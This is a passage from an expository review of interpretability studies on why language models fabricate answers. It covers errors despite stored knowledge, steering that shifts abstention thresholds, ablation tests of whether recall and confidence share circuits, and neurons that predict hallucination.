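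We can learn even less from failed corrections. Steering left at least 78% of the HK+ errors uncorrected, although the model had already answered each of those questions correctly six times. Steering can also change whether a model answers, as it did when Claude named a sport for Michael Batkin, so its effects don't always depend on stored facts.

### Errors that another phrasing corrects

Kim and colleagues (October 2026) used a more lenient test than Simhi's. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five decoding settings. If any version produced the right answer, they classed the original error as a semantic illusion. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they classed the error as a confabulation. The term "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question about how many animals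 of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. In the remaining 2%, the model was never right but expressed uncertainty at least once. These shares come from a constructed set of questions, so they don't estimate how often each error occurs in ordinary use. Ten paraphrases gave much the same labels as all 30 (kappa about 0.8). More paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit.

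The researchers then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original questions. The seven methods that rely on uncertainty corrected, on average, 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations, but they still corrected more of the semantic illusions. This is surprising if confabulations occur only because the model lacks a fact. Perhaps the facts that models lack are also hard to find in outside sources, or perhaps the methods did not supply the missing fact.

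Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions, and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. Wording could still affect individual answers if rewording turns some wrong answers right and about as many right answers wrong.

Kim's and Simhi's criteria can classify the same error in opposite ways. For half of the semantic illusions, Gemma answered at most about 5 of the 30 paraphrases correctly, and Llama at most about 4. If Simhi's method had used one of the wordings the model got wrong, it could easily have recorded six wrong answers and labelled the error HK-, even though by Kim's rule the model had access to the answer.

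### Two kinds of error or one scale

Simhi and colleagues said in 2024 that knowledge lies on a spectrum, but they left out the middle to simplify the analysis. Few questions fell in the middle, but a graded memory would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that facts are either present or absent.

To see why, suppose that a question has one right answer and one plausible wrong answer, and that the model gives each a score. If the right answer leads by d, the chance of sampling it at temperature T is

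P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

At the temperature of 0.5 that Simhi used, a lead of 3 gives the right answer a 99.8% chance, and a deficit of 3 gives it a 0.2% chance. Even if leads varied smoothly from one fact to another, the model would still answer most questions right every time or wrong every time.

The same scale could explain why steering helps HK+ more. In the invented numbers below, an altered prompt lowers every lead by 4 and steering raises it by 2.

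| Memory for the fact | Lead with original prompt | Lead with altered prompt | Lead after steering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | +8 | +4 | +6 | Right throughout |
| Moderate | +3 | −1 | +1 | HK+ error, corrected |
| Weak | −3 | −7 | −5 | HK- error, not corrected |

Steering corrects the HK+ error but not the HK- error, although the facts differ only in how strongly the model holds them. This difference could be what neuropsychologists call a resource artefact. Simhi and colleagues also trained classifiers that could partly distinguish HK+, HK- and correct answers from the model's activations, but a classifier could do this by detecting how strongly the model holds each fact. A better test would compare HK+ and HK- errors with the same deficit under the altered prompt. If steering still corrected more of the HK+ errors, strength alone would not explain the difference.

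Graded strength could also explain why rare facts are harder to recall. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. Of the facts it stored, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. They concluded that models store rare facts but often fail to retrieve them. But a model that stored rare facts more weakly could also pass the easy test, which supplies the original passage, and fail the harder recall test.

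Reverse questions are harder to explain this way. If each fact had a single strength, the direction of the question should not matter, and the disadvantage on reverse questions should not disappear when the model chooses from a list. A model might have a separate strength for each direction, but failing in one direction while succeeding in the other is what access failure means. Reverse questions are therefore better evidence that access failure is a distinct problem than the difference between HK+ and HK- is.

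### Failed access is not failed checking

An HK+ label does not show that the model failed to check its answer. In *HACK*, the model's certainty was below the threshold in 57% to 91% of HK+ errors, depending on the model, questions and measure. In these cases, the model failed to retrieve the answer, but its low certainty correctly marked the reply as doubtful, so a rule that withheld uncertain answers would have stopped the error. In the confident errors, the model failed to retrieve the answer and the certainty signal was also misleading.

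The experiments can't show whether the models would have abstained if the prompts had not encouraged answering. Each prompt included an example question with an answer, and *HACK* counted any reply that did not match the reference answer as a hallucination. The Alice-Bob prompt even states that guessing is better than not answering, so it may have lowered the threshold for answering as well as disrupting recall.

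Kim and colleagues tested the effect of inviting abstention by adding an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of errors, while expressions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The share of errors that no version of the question corrected hardly changed, at 38% without the instruction and 36% with it. This suggests that in many of the original confabulations, the models lacked the knowledge and also had a low threshold for answering.

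The labelling rule probably exaggerates the change, because a question no longer counted as a confabulation if the model expressed doubt about any version of it, even if the model fabricated answers to all the others. The rule also gives a correct answer priority over doubt. If a model gets a question wrong in one phrasing but right in another, the error is still labelled a semantic illusion, even if the model often says that it is unsure. The labels therefore can't show whether the invitation helped with access failures.

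## Does steering change whether a model answers without changing what it knows?

Simhi and colleagues used steering to look for stored facts. Other researchers have used it to make a model answer questions it would normally decline, or decline questions it would normally answer. If a steering vector changes how often a model abstains but not its forced-choice accuracy, the result is a single dissociation, meaning that the decision to answer changed while the model's knowledge stayed intact. Claude's reply of "chess" for Michael Batkin can't show this, because Claude had no knowledge of Batkin that could have stayed intact.

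### Features for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signs that a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A single feature often responds to something recognisable, such as a topic. The search had four steps.

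1. Collect basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata, and have Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete facts about them.
2. Call a name known if the model gets at least two facts right and unknown if it gets all of them wrong. Discard the rest.
3. Score each feature by how often it is active on the last token of known names, minus how often it is active on unknown ones (or the reverse, for features that mark unknown names).
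4. Rank features by their lowest score across the four types of name, so that a feature that works only for films ranks low.

In Gemma 2 2B, the best "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the best "unknown" feature on "Michael Joordan". The same features distinguished the film "12 Angry Men" from the nonexistent "20 Angry Men".

The researchers found these features in the base model, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, and used them to steer the chat version. They asked the chat model 100 questions about unknown names. When they boosted the "unknown" feature, it refused almost every time. When they altered the model's parameters so that no component could write to that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Boosting the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, although in one more dramatic example it made the model fabricate facts about Wilson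 Brown, an invented player it otherwise declined to discuss.

Besides prompting a refusal, boosting the "unknown" feature may also impair the model's recall of facts. Ferrando and colleagues found that it reduced attention to the name in the later heads that normally retrieve facts about it. Under this steering, the model refused to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. It may have become too cautious or lost access to the facts, and we can't tell which by counting refusals.

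### Claude's default refusal

Claude's default refusal, which Anthropic's researchers traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, works similarly. Without the chat format, the model continued a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features produces the refusal, and any name also activates "unknown name" features. Features specific to Michael Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress both groups, so the model answers "basketball".

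This mechanism misfired when Claude was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Without any intervention, Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who is less famous, but it fabricated one when the researchers boosted the same features.

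These experiments show how a familiar name can lead to a fabrication, but not why Claude didn't give a correct answer. Claude might have named a real paper by Karpathy if the question had been worded differently. In that case, it knew of a paper but failed to recall it.

Some results did not fit the proposed circuit. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse to answer the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to push features well beyond their activity on the original prompts to get interesting effects. They concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

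### Steering harder than the model does

Because steering needs such strong pushes, it may work through pathways the model does not ordinarily use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the Gemma features. They first reproduced the published effect by boosting the "unknown" feature, which raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names. They then set the feature near the top of its normal range, at the name's last token only. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When they set it as high as the published steering does, at the same token, abstention rose by 12 points.

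They also tested whether the "known" feature affects recall. Gemma was 11.2 points more accurate when a question used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream at that token from the first question to the second recovered almost all of the difference. Copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. This is only weak evidence that the feature affects checking and not recall, because the feature had no clear effect on checking either. At its normal values, it transferred only 5% of the difference in abstention between known and unknown names.

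Che and Li got a stronger effect from a cruder direction, the difference between a model's average activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, they set this direction to its unknown-name values on questions about known names. Abstention rose by about 40 percentage points, which is 89% of the difference between known and unknown names without steering. Values that occur without steering were therefore enough to make the model decline questions about people and things it knew. But the reverse change, which gave unknown names the values of known ones, removed just 7% of the difference. In Gemma, the first change produced 27% of the difference and the reverse change removed 61%. Other parts of Llama may compensate when this direction changes, or may carry the same information.

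Detecting an unknown name and declining to answer may also depend on different directions. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction separated invented names from real ones perfectly (AUROC of 1), but steering along it hardly changed refusals and made fabrication worse. Another direction controlled refusal but detected invented names poorly. Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the controlling one raised refusals from 13% to 60% in a stress test. The models' answers did not reflect the excellent detection signal, which resembles Koriat and Goldsmith's case of a person whose decisions hardly depend on their doubts.

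The direction that controls abstention also applies to reasons other than missing knowledge. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons to abstain: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. They built pairs of questions that differed only in the relevant part, such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. In Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, steering with the direction for one reason also changed abstention for the others, while steering with random vectors had no effect. Steering therefore partly changes a general tendency to decline, which fits a change in the answering threshold better than a change in how well the model detects missing facts.

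### A direction for confabulation

The experiments above concentrated on refusals, but Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, also checked how steering affected answers about real things. They asked Llama 3 8B about known and invented entities in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports and medical conditions. Asked about the early signs of the invented "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", the unsteered model listed headaches, facial pain and numbness. Steering in one direction made it reply that there was no such disorder, and steering in the other made it invent different symptoms.

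They extracted the direction from the celebrity questions alone and applied it to all the other categories. Stronger steering towards recall reduced fabrication. Moderate steering left answers about real entities largely unaffected in most categories, and the model lost facts about those entities only at extreme strengths.

This is closer to a single dissociation, because the researchers measured both factual answering and fabrication. They concluded that factual answering withstands steering better. But a resource artefact would produce the same result. The known entities included Leonardo da Vinci and insulin, which will have appeared many times in the training data. If steering did general damage, these facts would be among the last to be lost, just as brain damage impaired Lashley's rats least on the simple maze. A fairer test would use facts that the model can only just recall.

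### From confidence to abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues studied how confidence affects abstention. They converted SimpleQA into four-option multiple-choice questions and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in four phases, but steered only Gemma.

In phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen option, adjusted so that the probabilities matched actual accuracy on a separate set of questions. They also showed each model its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-4o got 63.7% of 1,000 questions right.

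In phase 2, the researchers added a fifth option, to abstain. They warned the model in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and that it was better to be "safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence in phase 1 predicted its abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or the availability of relevant text to retrieve. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, which the researchers call its implicit threshold.

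This threshold was soft, and GPT-4o was not very selective. Between the two phases, right answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0% of all questions and wrong ones from 36.3% to 13.4%. The option to abstain therefore removed about 53% of its right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, and accuracy among the answers it gave rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its confidence was much more informative than this small gain suggests, with a reported AUROC of 0.90, so a strict rule that kept only the most confident answers would have removed many more errors.

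Phase 3 tested whether changing confidence would change abstention. For each question, the researchers calculated a margin from the probabilities Gemma gave to the best real option and to abstaining:

m = C(best option) − C(abstain)

Their steering vector was the difference between Gemma's average activations on 25 questions with high margins and on 25 with low margins. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector did not directly contrast right answers with wrong ones. They then steered Gemma on 500 other questions. The vector was at most 6% as large as the residual stream's typical activations, whereas Ferrando and colleagues used vectors about twice as large as those activations.

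Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The researchers report how often it answered and how accurate those answers were at the strongest steering in each direction. Multiplying these two rates gives the share of all questions it answered correctly.

| Share of all questions | Steered towards low confidence | Steered towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
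| Answered | 33.5% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy among answers given | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right answers | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Wrong answers | 13.7% | 43.1% |

Steering Gemma towards high confidence made it answer far more questions, which more than doubled its right answers and more than tripled its wrong ones. Neither increase alone shows that Gemma gained or lost knowledge.

A lower threshold explains these numbers well. Gemma answered an extra 59.5% of the questions, made up of 30.1% right and 29.4% wrong, so about 51% of the additional answers were right. That is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the low-confidence steering had been suppressing many answers that Gemma could give correctly. It is also somewhat below 59.2%, as we would expect if Gemma had first answered the questions it was surest of and then added more doubtful ones. (This comparison assumes that steering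 did not change the answers Gemma was already giving, which averages can't confirm.)

The result doesn't prove that steering left Gemma's knowledge intact. Without the option to abstain, Gemma steered towards high confidence would have scored between 49.9% and 56.9%, depending on how many it got right of the 7% of questions it had declined to answer, and assuming its other answers stayed the same. In a later study with the same kind of questions, four models including Gemma 3 27B scored between 53.9% and 64.8% without steering. Steering could therefore have lowered Gemma's accuracy by as much as 15 points, or not at all. Under low-confidence steering, the possible range is 19.8% to 86.3%, which is too wide to be useful. Only forced-choice accuracy, measured with the steering still on, would show whether Gemma lost knowledge.

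### Confidence or threshold?

Kumaran and colleagues studied how steering changed abstention using mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among the routes it might take. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstain option to the real options, and 26.2% to a change in policy, or how often Gemma abstained at a given confidence in its best answer. They concluded that steering acts mainly on confidence and leaves the policy largely unchanged.

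That conclusion depends on what counts as confidence. Their measure of the confidence shift is the change in the margin:

shift = m(steered) − m(unsteered)

Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained when the margin was below zero. A vector that made the abstain option less attractive would lower the threshold for answering. This would raise the margin and look like a gain in confidence, even if Gemma's estimate of its own answer had not changed. The researchers also built the vector from high and low margins, which already depend on the abstain option. Abstaining had an average probability of 0.12 on the high-margin questions and 0.27 on the low-margin ones. Confidence in the best answer also differed, at 0.64 and 0.29, so the vector probably combines the two effects, and the 67.1% figure can't separate them.

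In phase 4, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. Abstention rose with the stated threshold, and for GPT-4o, confidence measured in phase 1 influenced abstention about as much as the instruction did. GPT-4o was more cautious than the instruction required. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%. Gemma mostly ignored the original wording, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. This phase gives clearer evidence than the mediation analysis that the threshold can change separately from confidence, because the threshold came from the prompt and the researchers had measured confidence before the model saw any threshold.

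The researchers also tested whether Gemma's activations held information about correctness that its confidence missed. A probe at the last token before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the adjusted confidence. After they accounted for both measures of confidence, the remaining correctness signal predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, which is practically chance. Gemma's decisions about whether to answer therefore followed its confidence, which predicted correctness only weakly, and did not seem to draw on other internal information about whether it was right.

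In all four models, the model's reported confidence predicted abstention beyond what the probabilities did, although it was worse than the probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran (2026) followed this up in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, where models answered a question, rated their confidence, and only later chose whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Across eight combinations of model and test, confidence ratings on a verbal scale predicted that later choice better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher. Confidence based on probabilities showed little or no such difference in most combinations.

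This could happen even if the ratings were only a noisy estimate of correctness, as long as the model used them to decide. Kumaran therefore removed everything that the ratings shared with the probabilities. The remainder still predicted the later choice but barely predicted correctness. In Gemma's activations, the directions for the decision and for correctness were roughly at right angles. Steering Gemma 4 along a direction specific to reported confidence changed how often it abstained. A vector that makes a model report more confidence may therefore make it more likely to answer, without changing any estimate of whether the answer is right.

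### Steering belief without changing solutions

Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, tested whether making a model more confident improves its work. They trained a probe to predict, from activations at the end of a problem, whether the model would go on to solve it. They matched solved and unsolved problems for length and topic, and the probe was right about 70–75% of the time. They treated its output as the model's belief that it could solve the problem, and used the probe's weights as the steering vector.

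| Problems | Probe's probability of success, before and after steering | Accuracy, before and after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 0.04 → 0.97 | 8.4% → 8.4% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.11 → 0.95 | 12.6% → 12.8% |
| Coding | 0.08 → 0.96 | 10.9% → 10.8% |
| Planning | 0.15 → 0.94 | 13.1% → 13.1% |

The solutions did not improve. Sanyal and colleagues infer that a model has separate systems for assessing and solving problems. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because adding a probe's weights to the activations it reads necessarily raises its output. The rise from 0.04 to 0.97 confirms that the researchers moved the activations, but not that they changed anything the model uses as a belief. To show that, they would have needed an independent sign of higher confidence, such as fewer abstentions.

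The low starting accuracy is also a problem. The researchers chose problems the model seemed likely to fail, and making a model more confident doesn't give it a method it lacks. Steering in the opposite direction is more informative, because accuracy can fall on problems the model is able to solve. They report that performance also didn't change when they steered solved problems so that the probe classified them as unsolvable. This supports the view that the direction has little to do with competence, but the direction may also have little to do with anything else the model does.

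*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) measures confidence, which the other study did not, but it does not measure competence. Its steering vectors raised or lowered the confidence that models stated on questions about mathematics and general knowledge, roughly in proportion to the strength of steering. The prompt asked the models only to state their confidence, not to solve the questions, so the experiment could not show whether steering would have changed their solutions. The two studies together do not show a dissociation between confidence and competence, because they used different vectors on different tasks.

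### Noticing without naming

Checking may have parts that can fail separately. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) told two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations. They then steered the models with vectors for 821 concepts, such as bread, and asked each model whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

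Neither model reported a thought in any trial without an injection. With an injection, Qwen reported a thought in up to 54% of its usable replies, depending on the layer, but it named the right concept in no more than 14%. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words, but they should have resembled the injected concept if the models had some access to it. The researchers conclude that models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying it.

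Some of the reports of detecting a thought may be a side effect of steering. At one setting the researchers considered good, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect a thought more often than that, so this side effect doesn't explain the whole result.

To separate noticing from naming, the researchers made the model's previous reply consist of the injected word. This improved naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and noticing by up to 11.4. Because both scores usually rose, the two could still depend on a shared process, with naming more sensitive to it. The result was clearer when the researchers stopped the injection before the model replied. Naming became much rarer, while noticing did not depend on continued steering.

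The pattern resembles Claude's error about Karpathy, in which a feature activated for a familiar name although the model lacked the fact it needed, and the model then gave a plausible answer. But an injected vector disturbs the model's processing, while not knowing a birthday doesn't, so a model that can notice the first may not be able to notice the second.

These results also suggest another explanation for some steering experiments. A model might abstain because it detects a disturbance, whatever the vector represents. This can't explain why random vectors had no effect in Qwen3-4B, or why opposite vectors moved Gemma's abstention in opposite directions.

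### At most a single dissociation

Steering can greatly change how often a model answers without an obvious loss of knowledge. The best evidence comes from Gemma 3 27B, where a small vector could raise or lower abstention and the additional answers were about as accurate as a lower threshold for answering would predict. There is also direct evidence from Llama 3 8B that moderate steering preserves answers about real entities, though mainly for easy facts. Together, these results make a single dissociation between answering and knowledge likely, but nobody has confirmed it by forcing a steered model to answer every question.

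Steering probably changes the model's threshold for answering without changing its knowledge or its monitoring signal. If steering only made a model more likely to answer, the model would stay at point N on the earlier plot of AUROC against forced-choice accuracy, the same point as the intact model, however many more answers it fabricated.

None of these experiments shows the other half of a double dissociation, in which steering reduces what a model can recall but leaves its monitoring intact. The "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 is a candidate, since it reduces attention to the name and so might block recall. But it also makes the model refuse, so it may well affect both recall and monitoring. Simhi and colleagues' vectors changed which answers models gave, but a count of corrected errors doesn't show whether confidence still tracked accuracy.

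## Does removing parts of a model damage recall and confidence separately?

Ablation might identify one part of a model whose removal impairs only recall and another whose removal impairs only monitoring, which steering has not done. In *SCIURus*, the most direct test so far, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded that recall and confidence depend largely on the same parts of a model.

### The shared-circuits hypothesis

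A circuit is a group of model components that together perform a task. Under the shared-circuits hypothesis, the circuits that find an answer also produce information about how uncertain that answer is. Alternatively, separate circuits may handle uncertainty, either by refining rough signals from the answering circuits or by calculating it independently.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers had to measure the model's confidence. They asked each question 32 times, recorded how often the model was right, and trained a probe to predict that share from the final layer's activations at the end of the question. If the model was right 47% of the time, the probe should output 0.47. They didn't use the probability of a particular answer because it mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model may split its probability between "gray squirrel" and "Eastern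 gray squirrel", which name the same animal. They trained probes for eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, and used five sets of mostly factual questions across the experiments.

### Restoring one piece at a time

Causal tracing runs the same question through the model three times. In the clean run, the model reads the question normally. In the corrupted run, researchers blank out the words that name the subject, so the model can't tell what the question is about. In the restored run, they blank out the same words but copy one piece of the clean run's activations back in. If the right answer returns, that piece carries information the model needs to answer, and if the probe's confidence returns, it carries information the probe needs.

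If the circuits are shared, restoring a piece should recover the same proportion of both. Let m be the probability that the model gives to the first token of the right answer, and p the probe's output:

(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Suppose blanking out the subject lowers m from 0.90 to 0.10 and p from 0.70 to 0.30. If restoring one piece raises p to 0.60, it recovers three quarters of the loss in p, so m should rise to 0.70.

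Teplica and colleagues used R² to measure how well this formula predicted m. An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than always guessing the average. R² was above 0.6 in most cases. They also shuffled the pieces 1,000 times for each question to see how well the formula would fit by chance. The real fit was significantly better than the shuffled fits in 403 of 414 combinations of model and question.

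These combinations exclude the questions that matter most for fabrication. The researchers started with 100 questions, but for each model they kept only the 48 to 55 for which the right answer's first token had a probability above 5%. This cutoff makes sense for the method, because removing parts of a model can't lower a probability much if it is already near zero. But it also removed cases in which the model was confidently wrong, such as a question about which instrument Terence Blanchard plays. In some of these cases, the probe's confidence may have tracked the model's own wrong answer.

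### Switching off layers

The researchers also removed parts of the models, each the attention or MLP half of a layer, by replacing the part's output with zeros. They first removed one part at a time and predicted that accuracy would fall by as much as the probe's average output changed. The prediction had a median R² of 0.33 and did better than it did with shuffled layers in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set.

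Removing only one part often does little damage to a large model, so the researchers also removed random sets of parts, giving each part a 20% chance of removal. They then used regression to estimate how much each part contributed to accuracy and to the probe's output. The two sets of contributions were significantly correlated in 31 of 32 combinations, though the strength of the correlation varied greatly (R² from 0.06 to 0.53).

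Beating shuffled layers is a low bar. With Llama 2 13B on a set called WebQuestions, the single-part prediction did so easily (p < 0.0001), although its R² was −0.78, meaning that it did worse than guessing the average. Six of the 38 combinations had a negative R². (The individual values in the paper's appendix have a median of about 0.5, which doesn't match the 0.33 in its main text.)

A more serious problem is that a separate, working monitor would produce much the same result. In the earlier invented example, Intervention 1 halved the number of right answers and left monitoring intact. The number of high-confidence answers still fell, from 62 to 41, because the monitor correctly marked many of the new errors as doubtful. Accuracy and average confidence therefore fall together when only recall is damaged. Teplica and colleagues found that the probe's average output stayed close to accuracy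 after many ablations, as we would expect if monitoring had survived.

Average confidence can follow damage closely even when confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On one set of science questions, the probe for Llama 2 13B had a balanced accuracy of 50.1%, where chance is 50%. Yet the single-part prediction had an R² of 0.84 on those questions, the second highest of all. Balanced accuracy scores only yes-or-no judgments, so the probe may still have ranked answers usefully. Only a measure such as AUROC, taken after each ablation, would show whether the damage had impaired monitoring.

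The single-part prediction also did not distinguish between rises and falls in confidence. The researchers chose this because severe damage sometimes raised the probe's output but rarely improved the model's accuracy. However, a model that gets fewer answers right and becomes more confident is a good candidate for failed monitoring, and under this test that result counts as evidence for shared circuits.

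Whole layers are coarse units, too. The attention or MLP half of a layer contains many heads or thousands of neurons, and two separate circuits could run through it side by side. Removing an early or late MLP layer sometimes left a model unable to write coherent language, which would damage recall and confidence even if they had nothing else in common. (The choice of zeros as a replacement, and the ability of other layers to compensate, complicate the result further.)

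Finally, the probe's prediction is separate from the model's own abstention. The probe was trained to predict correctness from any useful information in the final layer, which probably included the strength of the retrieved answer. Whether the model abstains might depend on some other signal that wasn't needed to predict correctness.

### Why the probe was easier to damage

In the tracing experiments, interventions generally affected the probe more than the model's answer. On its own, this is at most a single dissociation. The probe was trained on undamaged activations, so it may have been less reliable on unusual ones. A right answer, by contrast, can lose much of its lead over the alternatives before its probability drops noticeably. The difference could also be a resource artefact, meaning that confidence needs finer information than recall does and so is impaired more by the same damage.

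Another possible explanation is that some components serve confidence but not recall. To support it, researchers would have to find other components whose removal lowers accuracy but leaves confidence informative.

Some details of the tracing suggest partial separation. One question asks who owns Google Street View, so it already contains the answer, Google. Restoring that word lowered the probability of the right answer but raised the probe's confidence. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the model may have circuitry to stop it copying words from the question. They also found that attention heads in different layers often carried the answer and the uncertainty to the last token. They interpret these differences as small exceptions to a mostly shared system, which seems fair for the questions they traced.

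### The same layers at different tokens

Changing single tokens instead of removing whole layers gives a different result. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions along with its own earlier answers. A line break followed each answer, and then the model had to rate its confidence.

Steering at the line break changed the rating, even though the request for a rating came later and a token can only draw on what comes before it. Gemma's rating fell when the researchers replaced the activations at the line break with those from a question on which it had low confidence. The same kinds of intervention had no effect at the token just before the answer, whose activations produce the answer's first word. The rating also reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation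 in ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer in a distinct step after producing it. They found that a probe just after the answer could predict whether Gemma would later abstain, before the prompt offered that option. But the token before the answer also matters for abstention, since steering Gemma there changed how often it answered.

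This is good evidence that producing an answer and rating it are separate steps, but it does not show that recall and monitoring can be damaged separately. The answer was already in the prompt, so no intervention could have changed it or damaged recall.

The result is also compatible with the ablations. A transformer applies the same layers to every token, so a layer could help retrieve an answer at one token and evaluate it at the next. Removing the layer would damage both steps, while changing its activations at the line break would damage only the evaluation. Recall and monitoring could therefore be separate computations that use the same layers.

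### Errors that resemble recall

A separate monitor, if one exists, can detect errors only when the model's internal activity differs between right and wrong answers. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found this difference for some kinds of error but not others.

A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but the model strongly associates him with Chicago. The researchers call this an associated hallucination. If the model has no information about Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, the answer has little to do with her. They call this an unassociated hallucination.

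To sort the errors, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They labelled an error associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly, and 1,406 of its 8,787 errors were associated. The table compares the groups, and its first two rows use monthly Wikipedia views to measure how well known a subject is.

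| Llama 3 8B | Right answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers about the least-viewed subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers about the most-viewed subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| AUROC of a last-token probe that separates the errors from right answers | – | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Refusals after training to refuse unassociated errors | 29.5% | 28% | 82% |

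The most informative result is in the last row, where researchers trained the model to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering those it got right. On new questions, it usually refused when it would have made an unassociated error. But it refused no more often when it would have made an associated error than when it would have answered correctly, as if it could not distinguish the two cases.

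The sorting method explains some of this. It selects errors that depend on the subject even more than a typical right answer does, so they are bound to resemble right answers in that respect. The version published in 2026, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, acknowledges that the labelling makes the similarity in attention expected. It also cites separate evidence that corrupting the activations at the subject's name and at the last token strongly affected both right answers and associated errors. The new title is rightly more cautious. An AUROC of 0.69 is weak but well above chance, so the activations do contain some information about which of these answers are wrong.

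A monitor that compared answers with the facts should have caught more of the associated errors. The probes mainly detected whether the model had recalled something about the subject. That fits the shared-circuits hypothesis, because such a signal could be a by-product of recall, but it also fits a separate monitor that relies on the wrong evidence. Claude's "known entity" features would fail in the same way, since they can suppress a refusal when only the name is familiar. The study therefore limits what information a monitor could have more than where in the model it could be.

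It also does not show why the model gave the associated answer. Llama may not have stored Obama's birthplace, or it may have stored it but retrieved a stronger association instead. The researchers did not rephrase the questions to find out.

### A few neurons that predict fabrication

Neurons are much smaller units than layers, so studying them might reveal a separation between recall and confidence that removing layers would miss. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six models for neurons that predict fabrication.

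1. Ask each TriviaQA question ten times. Keep 1,000 questions that the model always gets right and 1,000 that it always gets wrong without declining to answer.
2. Measure how much each feedforward neuron contributes to its layer's output, both on the words that state the answer and on the other words.
3. Train a classifier to recognise the words of wrong answers from these contributions. A penalty pushes most neurons' weights to zero, so that only the most useful neurons remain.
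4. Call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.

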